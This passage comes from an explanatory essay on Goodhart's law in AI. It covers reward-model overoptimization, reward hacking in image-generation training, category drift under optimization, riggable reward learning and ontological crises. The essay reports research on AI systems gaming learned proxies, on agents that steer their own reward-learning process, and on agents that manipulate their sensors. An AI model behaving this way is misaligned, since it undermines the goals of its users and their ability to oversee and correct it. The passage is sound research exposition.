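where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues found the formula with searches of up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000.

The curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. If the gold score peaked at 100 candidates, for example, the formula would imply that searching about five million did no better than picking an answer at random. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score fell more slowly as the search got harder. Regressional Goodhart with normal errors can't explain the decline, because the gold score would keep rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. They note, for instance,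 that a reward model may learn from its training data that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

Later work shows that a decline is common but not universal. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues trained agents on proxies of varying quality in small simulated worlds, such as grids and trees. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. They explain the decline geometrically. The possible patterns of behaviour form a solid with flat faces, and the optimizer first moves through the interior in a direction that improves both rewards. When it hits a face, it has to slide along it, and the direction that still raises the proxy may lower the true reward. Similarly, a paperclip factory could at first improve both the shine and the grip of its clips, but once it has used all its steel,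 it can add shine only by giving up grip.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a result that the true score inevitably rises and then falls for a broad class of best-of-$n$-style methods. This result must depend on further assumptions about the errors, since Kwa and colleagues prove that the true score keeps rising with some errors.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* adds the amount of training data. Suppose the true scores of possible answers are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the proxy learns from $D$ pairwise comparisons, and the optimizer may move a divergence of at most $K$ from the original model. The average true gain can then be no more than

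$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pD)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term has a simple explanation. $D$ comparisons involve at most $2D$ answers, and the data carry no information about the quality of any others. However hard the optimizer searches, it can't reliably do better than the best relevant answer among those $2D$, and the maximum of many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number.

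Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model fit the predicted curve closely. They used 600 to 300,000 training comparisons and searched up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. The largest dataset was 500 times the size of the smallest, but the square root of the logarithm of its size was only about 40% greater. The formula also implies that the number of candidates worth searching grows roughly in proportion to the number of training comparisons. If an optimizer searches 1,000 times as many candidates with the same training data, it soon has no reliable basis for choosing among them.

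Accuracy on a fixed set of examples can be misleading. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of stories, then used these judges to train story-writing models. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing, and others gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a large reference judge on existing stories. But in seven of eight matched settings, the verdict-only judges produced the better writing model, according to the same reference judge.

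Training raised a reasoning judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%. The writer trained with the improved judge reached a rating of 803 but then fell to 501, when the writer trained with the 60% judge was at 542. The two sorts of judge also differed in how they learned, so reasoning itself may not be the cause, and a smaller check with a different reference judge was inconclusive. Still, Raychev and colleagues show that the judge that does better on familiar examples can be the worse one to optimize against. A paperclip detector with excellent test results could likewise be a poor target for an optimizer.

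### Do real detectors have heavy-tailed errors?

The main objection to the tail results is that their assumptions may not hold for learned concepts. Kwa and colleagues tested this on two openly available reward models. They scored 30,000 random sequences of text fragments and 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The scores of the written sequences were roughly normal, with no sign of a heavy tail. An automated search for high-scoring sequences also found no enormous scores, although it covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, because a very large error would usually produce a very large score.

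The objection is even stronger for a paperclip detector whose scores run from 0 to 1. Such a score has no tail, so theorems about ever higher thresholds don't apply directly. This rules out the most dramatic results, but not the one-in-1,000 example, which needs only a few bad designs that score slightly higher than the good ones.

Light-tailed error doesn't guarantee that true scores will hold up under hard search. Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall, although the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested look light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because the error is not independent of the goal. In their example, the detector scores very good and very bad designs perfectly but makes normally distributed errors on middling ones. If those errors are large enough, nearly all the top scores go to middling designs, even though the detector is right on average at every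 level of quality.

Heavy tails might also appear when an optimizer changes what it measures. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation system whose users come to prefer what they have already seen. The measure was correct except that it underestimated this effect. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best version had a true score of 56,539, but the version with the highest measured score had a true score of 986. The errors looked heavy-tailed, though El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't consider such a simple model compelling evidence about real systems.

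Maier and colleagues argue that the strong form of Goodhart's law is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the error can grow along every dimension that the training data do not constrain. That shows that large errors are possible, but not that the error has a heavier tail than the goal, so the claim goes beyond what the theorems prove. Their other claim, that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, is harder to answer. Gao and colleagues could predict where the true score would peak, but only because they could score any answer with a gold model. The people who ordered paperclips can check designs by hand, but only a small fraction of those a machine can compare.

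## What happens to pictures of objects under optimization

Stretched goal concepts are easy to spot in pictures, because anyone who has seen a tennis racket can tell whether a picture of one looks right. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, a model that generates pictures from written prompts. They used about 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. With every learned score they used as the reward, the trained model drew objects that could not exist or could not work.

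### Four rewards and the same broken rackets

The experiments used four rewards:

- HPS, a preference score that predicts which pictures people will like;
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that looks for the things a prompt mentions;
- a text-image judge, which estimates whether a picture matches its prompt;
- the preference score and the detector together.

Each reward mainly improved what it measured. Optimizing for the preference score produced over-saturated pictures that matched their prompts less well, and the measurements began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Optimizing for the detector or the judge produced plainer scenes centred on the requested object, which matched the prompts better but scored lower on preference and beauty. The combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains, although the colours were still too strong.

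Visual defects in the structure of objects and figures appeared under all four rewards. Tennis rackets had warped, physically implausible shapes. Some figures had duplicate limbs, some objects had overlapping outlines, and one human body merged with the head of a bear. Hong and colleagues call these defects a blind spot that all the rewards share.

### Can the scores tell a broken object from a sound one?

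The researchers tested this directly with 202 pairs of generated pictures. Both pictures in a pair came from the same prompt, but people had judged one free of visual defects and the other defective. For each pair, a reward got one point if it scored the defect-free picture higher and half a point for a tie. The table shows the results for the three single rewards, two other scores from the same test, and a new reward the researchers built to detect defects.

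| Score | Sound picture higher | Tie | Defective picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference score (HPS) | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| Text-image judge | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| MANIQA, an image-quality score | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| New defect reward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

The preference score picked the sound picture 108 times out of 202, which is no better than guessing, since a fair coin would do at least that well in about 18% of attempts. MANIQA picked it only 80 times, which is worse than guessing, since a coin would do that badly only about once in 500 attempts. Using MANIQA as an optimizer's reward might therefore encourage defects.

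The detector has a different problem, which is that it gave both pictures the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs. Its accuracy of 58% makes it look almost as poor as the preference score, but when it gave the two pictures different scores, it was right 46 times out of 59, or 78% of the time. That is close to the new reward's 80%. A tie puts no pressure on the image model to draw either a broken racket or a sound one.

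The scores differed sharply on one pair of pictures, made from a prompt for a handbag to the left of a toaster. The detector gave both pictures 0.9. The judge gave the defective picture a perfect 1.0 and the sound one 0.60, and the preference score was also higher for the defective one. Only the new reward scored the sound picture higher, at 0.79 compared with 0.44 for the defective one.

### What the new reward repaired

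The new reward, called ArtifactReward, is a general vision-language model with a carefully chosen question. Hong and colleagues started by asking whether a picture contained anything unrealistic. An automatic procedure then rewrote the question again and again, using about 200 labelled pictures to find the wording that best separated sound pictures from defective ones. If $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ are the probabilities that the model gives to the answers "yes, there are defects" and "no", the reward is

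$$R=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

The paper doesn't say whether the 200 labelled pictures were separate from the 202 test pairs. If they overlapped, the accuracy on new pictures may be lower than 80%.

Adding this reward to each of the four training set-ups made the pictures look more realistic. The next table gives realism ratings by GPT-4o, a language model that can also judge images, for two sizes of Janus-Pro.

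| Training reward | Small model, reward alone | Small model, defect reward added | Large model, reward alone | Large model, defect reward added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.36 | – | 0.55 | – |
| Preference score | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Detector | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Text-image judge | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Preference score and detector | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

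Realism rose in all eight comparisons. The oversaturated colours also faded, and the pictures usually matched their prompts slightly better. But under the preference score, the small model's beauty rating fell from 0.61 to 0.55. Some gains also did not appear in every comparison. When the large model trained on the preference score and detector together, for example, the new reward did not change how well the pictures matched their prompts, and the pictures scored slightly lower for perceived quality on a second benchmark.

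The visual defects became less common but did not disappear, which is unsurprising for a reward that scored the defective picture higher in 39 of the 202 pairs. The 80% figure describes pictures that nobody had selected for exploiting this reward's errors, and the experiments didn't test how accurate the reward remains under harder search. They also relied on other models to rate the results, so a fault that neither GPT-4o nor the new reward detects would not lower either score.

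The first row of the table casts some doubt on the claim that optimization broke the rackets. In the small model, realism rose after training with any of the four original rewards. In the large model, it fell under the preference score alone and the detector alone, but rose under the other two. The gallery of distorted rackets has no column for the untrained model, so it doesn't show how many defects were already there. There is strong evidence that these rewards fail to remove broken objects, but weaker evidence that optimizing them creates broken objects, although the large model's results suggest that this sometimes happens.

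### A picture of a racket is not a racket

A tennis racket needs a stiff frame, tightly stretched strings, and a handle firm enough to swing. None of the original rewards tests for these. The detector responds to the visible signs of a racket, which a warped frame with a patch of mesh may well have. In terms of the theories of artifact kinds, these rewards depend on recognizable appearance but not on the structure that lets a racket return a ball.

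The new reward comes closer, but it still concerns appearance. An example of its final question lists irregular lighting, the placement of objects, blending errors, and other anomalies that make a picture look unreal. It doesn't cover whether the strings reach the frame or whether anyone could play with the racket. A flawless picture of a racket with slack strings would probably pass, and a picture of a sound racket in strange lighting might fail. Looking real and being usable often go together, because an object with an impossible shape usually looks wrong. But for a designer who wanted working rackets, the new reward would have reduced only the faults that make a picture look wrong.

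A picture of a racket can't hit a ball, and none of the pictures is a racket under any of the function or intention theories of what makes a made object a racket. The experiments therefore show which pictures score well, but they don't directly show what a machine would build if it had to make rackets.

The results need care even as evidence about recognition, because the model's concept of a racket may not have stretched, although its concept of a good picture of one did. People call the bad pictures "distorted tennis rackets", so presumably they can see what the pictures show. If the question is only whether a picture shows a racket, as a child's drawing can, the detector's equal scores for the sound and distorted versions may be correct. But the people who wrote the prompts wanted a picture that could pass for a photograph of a real racket, and the detector is a poor proxy for that.

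Failures could be less or more severe when an optimizer produces physical objects instead of pictures. An image model can draw a body that merges with a bear's head, but a factory can't bend steel into an impossible shape, so physics would rule out some of the worst failures. But a physical object can also have faults that no photograph shows. A paperclip made of wire too soft to grip looks just like a good one, so an optimizer that chose clips by their photographs wouldn't select against soft wire.

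### An image that outscores a face

The Janus-Pro experiments changed a model that draws many pictures. A more direct test is to change a single picture until its score is as high as possible. Bladon and Bent (2026) did this in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, using a model that predicts human brain activity. One of their targets was the fusiform face area, a region that responds more to faces than to other objects. Their program adjusted a grey image for 3,000 steps to raise the predicted activity in that area above the average for the rest of the cortex, with a small penalty on fine texture.

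| Image | Predicted activity in the face area |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimized image | 0.339 |

The optimized image's predicted activity was about four times as far above the average level as the photograph's. The comparison used only one photograph and one drawing. Nobody showed the image to a person in a scanner, and a real brain's face area might respond to it less strongly than the model predicts. If it responded as strongly as predicted, the result would be more unsettling, because it would suggest that part of the users' own face-recognition system can respond more strongly to an optimized image than to a real face.

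The optimizer had left the range of ordinary photographs, but all five runs still produced face-like content, such as eyes, the ridge of a nose, or the outline of a mouth and jaw. A higher score didn't reliably mean a better face. Bladon and Bent report that the clearest face they produced did not have the highest score, and they recommend that people choose examples by looking at them.

They also compared grey images with colour ones. Colour gave the optimizer three times as many values to adjust, but the score rose only from 0.339 to 0.343. The main difference was a pink and teal tint with a layer of fine texture over the face. These patterns raise the predicted activity, but people would not regard them as part of a face. Restricting the search to coarse grey images removed them and barely lowered the score, so the result of a hard search depends on which images the optimizer can make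 as well as on the score.

### Failures that leave the objects intact

Image models can fail under optimization in other ways besides producing broken structure. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 against their own reward model and tracked PickScore, a separate preference score not used in training. Both scores rose at first, but PickScore later stalled or fell. As training went on, Stable Diffusion also began to sometimes add people to scenes whose prompts hadn't mentioned any, because the reward model tended to score pictures with people higher. It also drifted towards an anime style unless the prompt asked for realism.

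In such a picture, the only flaw may be a stranger standing in front of a correctly drawn building. This fits extremal Goodhart better than the broken rackets do. Perhaps people preferred many of the training pictures that had human figures, but the model applied that preference to scenes where nobody wanted figures.

*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares its training method with an earlier one, SEIKO. Both train Stable Diffusion to score higher for beauty. The two versions reached almost the same score but produced very different results.

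| Measure | SEIKO | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty, the target | 7.80 | 7.87 |
| Match with the prompt (ImageReward) | −1.69 | 1.14 |
| Variety among pictures (DreamSim) | 0.24 | 0.53 |

The two models look equally good in the first row, but the other rows show that SEIKO's pictures had largely stopped matching their prompts and become much more alike. Kang and colleagues call these failures semantic collapse and diversity collapse. Both methods penalized departures from the original model, so such a penalty alone did not prevent collapse. The results also suggest that a high score need not ruin the pictures, because the new method scored slightly higher than SEIKO without ruining them.

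### Drawing a typical face and drawing the highest-scoring one

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from image models that are not trained to maximize a score. Such a model learns from a large collection of pictures and then samples, meaning it draws new pictures that resemble them. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives the example of a website of computer-generated faces. Almost none of the faces had an unusual shape, although Grace once saw one made of neon green goo.

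Grace was answering Yudkowsky's argument that human values are fragile because leaving out a single component, such as boredom, could lead to a future that people would hate. Grace pointed out that faces could be called fragile too, since a face without a nose looks wrong. But image models learn from many examples and don't leave out the nose, as a child drawing from memory might. Grace argued that if an AI learned human values as well as image models have learned faces, its version might be close enough, and more data would bring it closer.

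The distorted rackets support part of this. In those pictures, Janus-Pro typically drew the parts that everyone knows a racket or a person has, but got their number or arrangement wrong. Lists of essential features, like those philosophers propose for artifact kinds, would be a poor guide to such errors. But faces are also a favourable example, because they have much the same layout, photographs of them are plentiful, and people are extremely good at noticing errors in them. People are much worse at judging whether an unfamiliar device would hold paper, let alone whether a whole future would be good, so their corrections would teach a model less about those things.

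Critics replied that drawing normal faces shows only that a model can imitate existing examples. To do better than any example, a system has to search for something that scores well, and the image that a face detector scores highest is not a face. Defenders of Grace answered that face generators don't work by searching for the highest score. If we set a generator's random inputs to their most likely values to get its single most typical face, it still draws an ordinary person.

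Both sides are right about the operation they describe, because the same error in a concept can be nearly harmless when sampling and make the concept useless when optimizing. In the earlier example, a sampler would draw a bad design about once in a thousand attempts, while an optimizer that compared 10,000 designs would almost always choose a bad one.

Grace also asked what a goal very close to the human one, but disastrous, would look like. The answer depends on what "close" means. Let $U$ be how good an object is by the users' standards and $U'$ the score that a machine has learned, and suppose that they never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ for *any possible object*. If $a$ is the object with the highest learned score and $b$ is the one that users would like best, then

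$$U(a)\;\ge\;U'(a)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;U'(b)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;U(b)-2\varepsilon$$

The machine's choice is worse than the best one by at most $2\varepsilon$, however hard it searches, so errors are safe if they are small everywhere. The critics accepted this but expected a different kind of error, where the learned score is almost perfect in ordinary situations and completely wrong in a few others. Tests on ordinary pictures can't distinguish this kind of error from one that is small everywhere.

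The face-area images fall between the two positions. The optimized image outscored the photograph by a wide margin, as the critics would expect, but it kept recognizable eyes and noses, so the claim that the highest-scoring image is not a face may not hold for every scorer and every kind of search. The Janus-Pro results also lie in between. After reinforcement learning, the model still samples its pictures from a range, though one that training has shifted towards higher scores, rather than outputting the single highest-scoring picture. Its rackets may therefore understate what a full search would find.

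Whether sampling or maximizing is appropriate depends on what people ask for. Someone who wants a paperclip like the ones already on the desk can use a sampler, which will rarely produce a speck. But a sampler that has learned only from existing clips is also unlikely to propose a new device that holds paper but doesn't look like a clip. Someone who wants as many paperclips as possible from a tonne of steel is asking for a maximum, and typical clips won't achieve it.

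## Search that changes the population of things

An optimizer that turns tonnes of steel into new objects changes which objects are common, and some concepts depend on what is common. *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* suggests that people formed the category "bird" by observing the birds that exist. In *Declustering, reclustering, and filling in thingspace*, Stuart Armstrong asks how someone powerful could break up such a category by adding new things to the world.

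### Penguins, Lincoln and happy humans

Penguins waddle on land, swim well and live in cold climates. Armstrong imagines that genetic engineers fill the world with other animals that do the same, called "panguens". Most are mammals that bear live young, but some lay eggs and suckle their young, like the platypus. All have fins of some sort, though only 10% have fins like a penguin's wings. They can all interbreed with each other and with penguins, and some differ from penguins only in a few details. Panguens form a tight cluster that is clearly not a cluster of birds, and penguins lie inside it. Although penguins haven't changed, anyone who draws categories around clusters will now group them with panguens.

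Making Abraham Lincoln count as a bird is harder. Bird-human hybrids would connect people to birds, but Lincoln would still also be a mammal, because humans are so close to the other apes. Killing all the apes and monkeys would weaken that connection, but Armstrong instead imagines adding hybrids between lizards and every mammal species except humans. Having a lizard hybrid then becomes a natural part of the definition of a mammal, and Lincoln no longer fits it.

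This trick adds both new points and a new dimension to the space. *Blood Is Thicker Than Water* argues that causal structure explains categories more deeply than clusters in such a space do. A defender of Lincoln could say that having lizard hybrids shouldn't count, however common it becomes, because it explains nothing else about a mammal.

In Armstrong's example of happy humans, an AI makes toy robots that satisfy a definition based on smiles and hormones. The definition doesn't change, because it covered such robots from the start. Fixing it in advance therefore wouldn't exclude them, whereas fixing the definition of a bird before anyone bred panguens would keep penguins among the birds. Armstrong would rather start from the set of actual humans and have the AI extend it as people would, an approach known as concept extrapolation.

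### Chickens and St. Bernards

People have already changed some animal populations on a very large scale. Bennett, Thomas and colleagues (2018) report in *The broiler chicken as a signal of a human reconfigured biosphere* that 22.7 billion chickens are alive at any one time, and that domestic poultry weighs about three times as much as all wild birds combined. Modern broilers, chickens raised for meat, weigh four to five times as much as a 1957 breed and are unlikely to survive to maturity.

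In 2008, *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* still placed chickens far from the centre of the bird cluster. Yet in 2009, according to Bennett and colleagues, Europe had more chickens than birds of the 144 most numerous wild species combined. Perhaps chickens seem atypical because people form the category from the birds they see, and most broilers spend their five to seven weeks of life in sheds. Or perhaps people give each species equal weight, however many members it has.

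A machine that computed the average bird would also get very different results depending on whether it weighted birds by number or by mass. *Utilizing Flaxseed as an Antimicrobial Alternative in Chickens* gives newer figures of 27 billion poultry and slightly over 50 billion wild birds. This makes poultry about a third of all birds by number, though they are about three quarters by mass.

The typical member of a dog breed can change while the breed's line of descent continues. In the eighteenth century, St. Bernards were fairly light, medium-sized working dogs that varied a good deal in appearance. From the late nineteenth century, breeders favoured heavy heads and short snouts, which are now typical of the breed. Geiger and Sánchez-Villagra (2018), in *Similar rates of morphological evolution in domesticated and wild pigs and dogs*, measured 72 St. Bernard skulls from 1885 to 2012 and found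 that the palate had become wider, the skull higher, and the snout more tilted. They also expected changes in bull terriers and Newfoundlands but found no significant ones, though they had only 17 bull terrier skulls and 8 Newfoundland skulls.

### Can descent hold a boundary in place?

A commenter on Armstrong's post replied that we can define categories by causal descent. Biologists often do this. According to a note in the science review Inference, people are mammals because they descend from the most recent common ancestor of all mammals, and which features help us recognize a mammal is a separate question. If penguins are birds because their ancestors were, no number of panguens can change that, because adding panguens doesn't change penguins' ancestry. On this view, panguens are hybrids that descend from both penguins and mammals. Lincoln's classification doesn't change either, because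 none of his ancestors was a bird-human hybrid.

Defining a category by descent retains its old members but does much less to exclude new ones. *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins* discusses an example from Soares, the head of an AI research institute. If a fish is any descendant of the last common ancestor of everything that is clearly a fish, then dolphins, frogs, birds and humans are all fish. Panguens would likewise be at least partly birds, and so would anything an optimizer bred from them.

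The comments on *Declustering, reclustering, and filling in thingspace* raise a similar difficulty about happy humans. If we want an AI to increase the number of happy humans, we can't require that they come into existence independently of the AI. One suggestion was to require that they be causally downstream of humans. But molecular smiley faces could also meet this condition if their precise form depended on what humans are like. The causal definition works for birds because we can specify that they were produced by evolution, with no AI involved.

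Being "causally downstream" of something is a much weaker condition than being biologically descended from it. A rule that required ordinary reproduction would exclude the smiley faces, but paperclips don't reproduce. The nearest equivalent for them is copying, and a machine can copy a paperclip's loops in an object 20 nanometres long.

Descent is also hard to check directly. A letter to *Inference* points out that biologists infer common ancestors from shared features, such as the feathers and skull that penguins share with other modern birds. This is reasonable for penguins, whose features did not evolve to mislead biologists, but less safe when an optimizer selects for the same features we use to infer descent.

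### How the average clip moves

Suppose a machine's concept of a paperclip follows the average length of the clips in existence. The old clips are 3 centimetres long, and the machine makes copies that are 1 centimetre long. If there are $r$ new clips for every old one, the average length in centimetres is

$$\bar L=\frac{3+r}{1+r}$$

A copy a third as long uses $1/27$ of the steel, so the average changes more slowly if we weight each clip by its steel.

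| New clips per old clip | Average by number | Average by weight of steel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 cm | 3.00 cm |
| 1 | 2.00 cm | 2.93 cm |
| 9 | 1.20 cm | 2.50 cm |
| 99 | 1.02 cm | 1.43 cm |

Even in the last row, the new clips contain less than four times as much steel as the old ones.

The average clip length could keep falling if the machine used it to decide what to make next. Suppose the machine accepts any clip at least 80% as long as some reference length, and always makes the shortest clip it accepts. The next table shows the length of its new clips for three choices of reference length. In the middle column, each round adds as many clips as already exist. In the last column, the machine melts down all the old clips after each round, leaving only the new ones.

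| Round | Reference fixed at 3 cm | Average of all clips ever made | Average of clips that exist now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 cm | 2.40 cm | 2.40 cm |
| 5 | 2.40 cm | 1.57 cm | 0.98 cm |
| 10 | 2.40 cm | 0.93 cm | 0.32 cm |

If the reference is fixed, the machine can get at most about twice as many clips from the same steel. If the reference is the clips that exist now, each round's clips are 80% as long as those they replace, and by round 64 they are shorter than 20 nanometres. Including every clip ever made in the reference slows the shrinking but doesn't set a minimum length.

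### Learning from the optimizer's products

A similar feedback can affect the philosophers' definitions. Under the theory of copied kinds, whether something is a clip depends partly on its ancestry, and once an optimizer has made most of the clips in existence, the next factory will probably copy one of those. The theory is partly protected from this, because specks that a machine copies only to raise the count seem to start a separate lineage, however many there are.

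Thomasson's condition is more exposed to changes in the population. It requires a maker's concept to match that of some group of prior makers, and Thomasson says later makers may acquire the concept from the first prototype or from later copies. If 99 clips in 100 come from the optimizer, a new maker will probably learn the concept from those. Bloom's proposal requires a new chair to belong to the same kind as "current and previous" chairs, so it explicitly includes the newest products in the reference group.

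According to Thomasson, people who aren't involved in producing a kind of artifact may be entirely ignorant or mistaken about it. If every human paperclip factory closed, the people who first asked for paperclips could end up in that position. But Thomasson also allows that separate traditions can make the same kind of thing, and that one kind can develop in two directions. Human manufacturers who kept their own concept of a paperclip wouldn't have to defer to the machine, and "paperclip" might come to name two kinds, which would make an instruction to make paperclips ambiguous.

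### Whether people's boundaries move too

Human inspectors' standards can also shift with the population they judge. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue. After 200 dots, they made blue dots rarer for some participants, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The effect persisted when participants were warned about the change, told to be consistent, or offered money for being consistent. It also appeared when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were ethical. When blue dots became more common, people's concept of blue narrowed.

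If these results apply to paperclips, an optimizer that filled the inspectors' trays with near-misses could lead them to accept objects they would once have rejected. Later work makes this less certain. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, review experiments in which people widened a rare category when they got no feedback but narrowed it when told whether each answer was right. In more realistic tasks, such as spotting road hazards, people without feedback did not reliably widen the category. Giving the inspectors feedback would require somebody who already knows which objects are paperclips.

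A machine's categories may shift in the opposite direction from those of its inspectors. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor trained a very small neural network to sort numbers as high or low, using data in which high numbers became rare halfway through. On a test with a similar imbalance, the network recognized nearly all the common items but only 61% of the rare ones. It showed no such bias on a balanced test. Larger networks gave similar results. So if ordinary clips became rare, people might apply the word "paperclip" more widely while a network missed many of the ordinary clips that remained.

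### Goals that the agent can steer

An optimizer could change the population without aiming to. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) studies shifts in a learner's inputs caused by its own predictions or behaviour, as when a content recommender changes who uses it. A learner may act as if it had no incentive to cause such shifts, then start causing them after engineers change the training method.

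In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analyse agents that learn their goal while pursuing it. An agent told to maximize whatever reward somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't change what was written, but an agent told to maximize the reward that will be in the envelope an hour from now can write its own. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "riggable" if the agent's choice of actions can change the reward function it should expect to learn, and "uninfluenceable" if the process only discovers facts about the environment that the agent's actions don't alter.

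The paper's main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker, worth 10 points, or a doctor, worth 1. The child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, so choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing the goal. Even if asking the mother loses the child a point whichever career is right, the child asks her and gets 9 points instead of 1. In a simulation where both parents would say doctor, the agent went straight for the banker's money without asking either parent.

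A goal of making things like the clips that exist now resembles the envelope that the agent can still fill, because the machine can increase its score both by making clips and by changing what a clip has to be like. Referring to the clips that existed on a fixed past date prevents the second, but it also ignores any improvements people make later. Armstrong and colleagues suggest a way around this with a third envelope, which holds the reward somebody *would* have written if nobody had switched the agent on. For paperclips, this would be the designs people would have developed without the machine, which the machine would have to estimate.

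The table sorts the definitions by whether an optimizer's products can move them.

| What makes something a paperclip | Can the optimizer's clips move the boundary? |
|---|---|
| A list of properties fixed in advance | No |
| Resemblance to the clips of a fixed past date | No |
| Match with the makers of a fixed past date | No |
| Resemblance to clips people would have made without the machine | No |
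| A history of copying clips because they held paper | Partly: new clips extend the lineage, but the reason for copying still counts |
| Match with some group of earlier makers | Yes, if the optimizer counts as a maker |
| Same kind as current and previous clips | Yes |
| Closeness to the average clip in existence | Yes |
| Acceptance by people today | Yes, if the clips they see change their judgment |

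The definitions with a plain "no" also have a drawback for the users. Armstrong and colleagues note that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, since the agent can influence those people. A designer who wants a completely uninfluenceable concept of a paperclip therefore has to define it correctly before switching the machine on, including what "resemblance" means for objects that nobody has seen.

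## When the agent's picture of the world changes

Designers who define a paperclip before switching the machine on have to rely on some model of the world, and the machine may later adopt a different one. For example, Arbital's formula for the paperclip maximizer counts the seconds that each clip lasts. In Newtonian physics, a clip's lifetime is the same by every clock, but in relativity, moving clocks run slow. If a clip circles the factory at 99% of the speed of light and rusts away after 100 years by its own clock, it lasts about 709 years by the factory's clock. The formula doesn't specify which clock to use. The machine gets about seven times as much utility from the fast clip as from an otherwise identical clip at rest if it uses the factory's clock, but the same utility from both if it uses each clip's own clock.

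Peter de Blanc calls this situation an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). The agent's goal refers to states or objects in its old ontology and may have no clear meaning in the new one. De Blanc's example is an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It calculates the temperature from the movement of atoms, but a quantum model may contain no clearly defined atoms.

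The agent could avoid the crisis if its goal concerned only its own sensor readings, which remain the same kind of thing under any theory. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the readings are only a proxy for the changes people want in the world, and the agent may try to manipulate the readings.

### Translating a goal from one model to another

De Blanc works with finite state models, which have a fixed number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, and the old state and the action determine the probability of each new state. The agent then receives a sensor reading, whose probabilities depend on the new state. A table of transition probabilities $T^x$ for each action $x$ and a table of sensor probabilities $A$ therefore describe the whole model.

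Let $O_0$ be the old model and $O_1$ the new one, and let $U_0$ give a utility to every state of $O_0$. The translation is a map $\phi$ that turns each new state $s$ into a probability distribution over the old states $r$. The utility of a new state is then an average of old utilities:

$$U_1(s)=\sum_r \phi(r\mid s)\,U_0(r)$$

To find a good $\phi$, de Blanc adds a second map, $\psi$, from old states to new ones. Each model should be able to simulate the other. To predict what action $x$ does in the new model, we can translate the starting state into the old model, apply the old transition table, and translate the result back. This gives $\psi T_0^x\phi$, which should be close to $T_1^x$. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings. The procedure chooses the two maps that minimize

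$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\psi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi)$$

where $D$ adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between matching columns of two tables. The utility function appears nowhere in this expression. Only the structure of the two models determines the translation, whatever the agent's goal is.

In De Blanc's worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A simple search program, run ten times from random starting points, found several possible translations. The table shows the best one. The last column, added here, shows how the same map would translate a different goal.

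| Square in the new model | Square in the old model | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 0 | 0 |
| Second | Second | 0 | 0 |
| Third | Second or third, about half each | 0 | 0.50 |
| Fourth | Third | 0 | 1 |
| Fifth | Fourth | 1 | 0 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect. This is an easy case, because the right end has its own sensor reading and a goal about sensor readings would produce the same behaviour. The last column is a harder test. The old third square was two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. No square in the longer corridor is at both distances, and the map gives full utility to the square next to the right end and half to the middle square. Someone who had chosen the third square for its distance from the left end would prefer the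 middle square.

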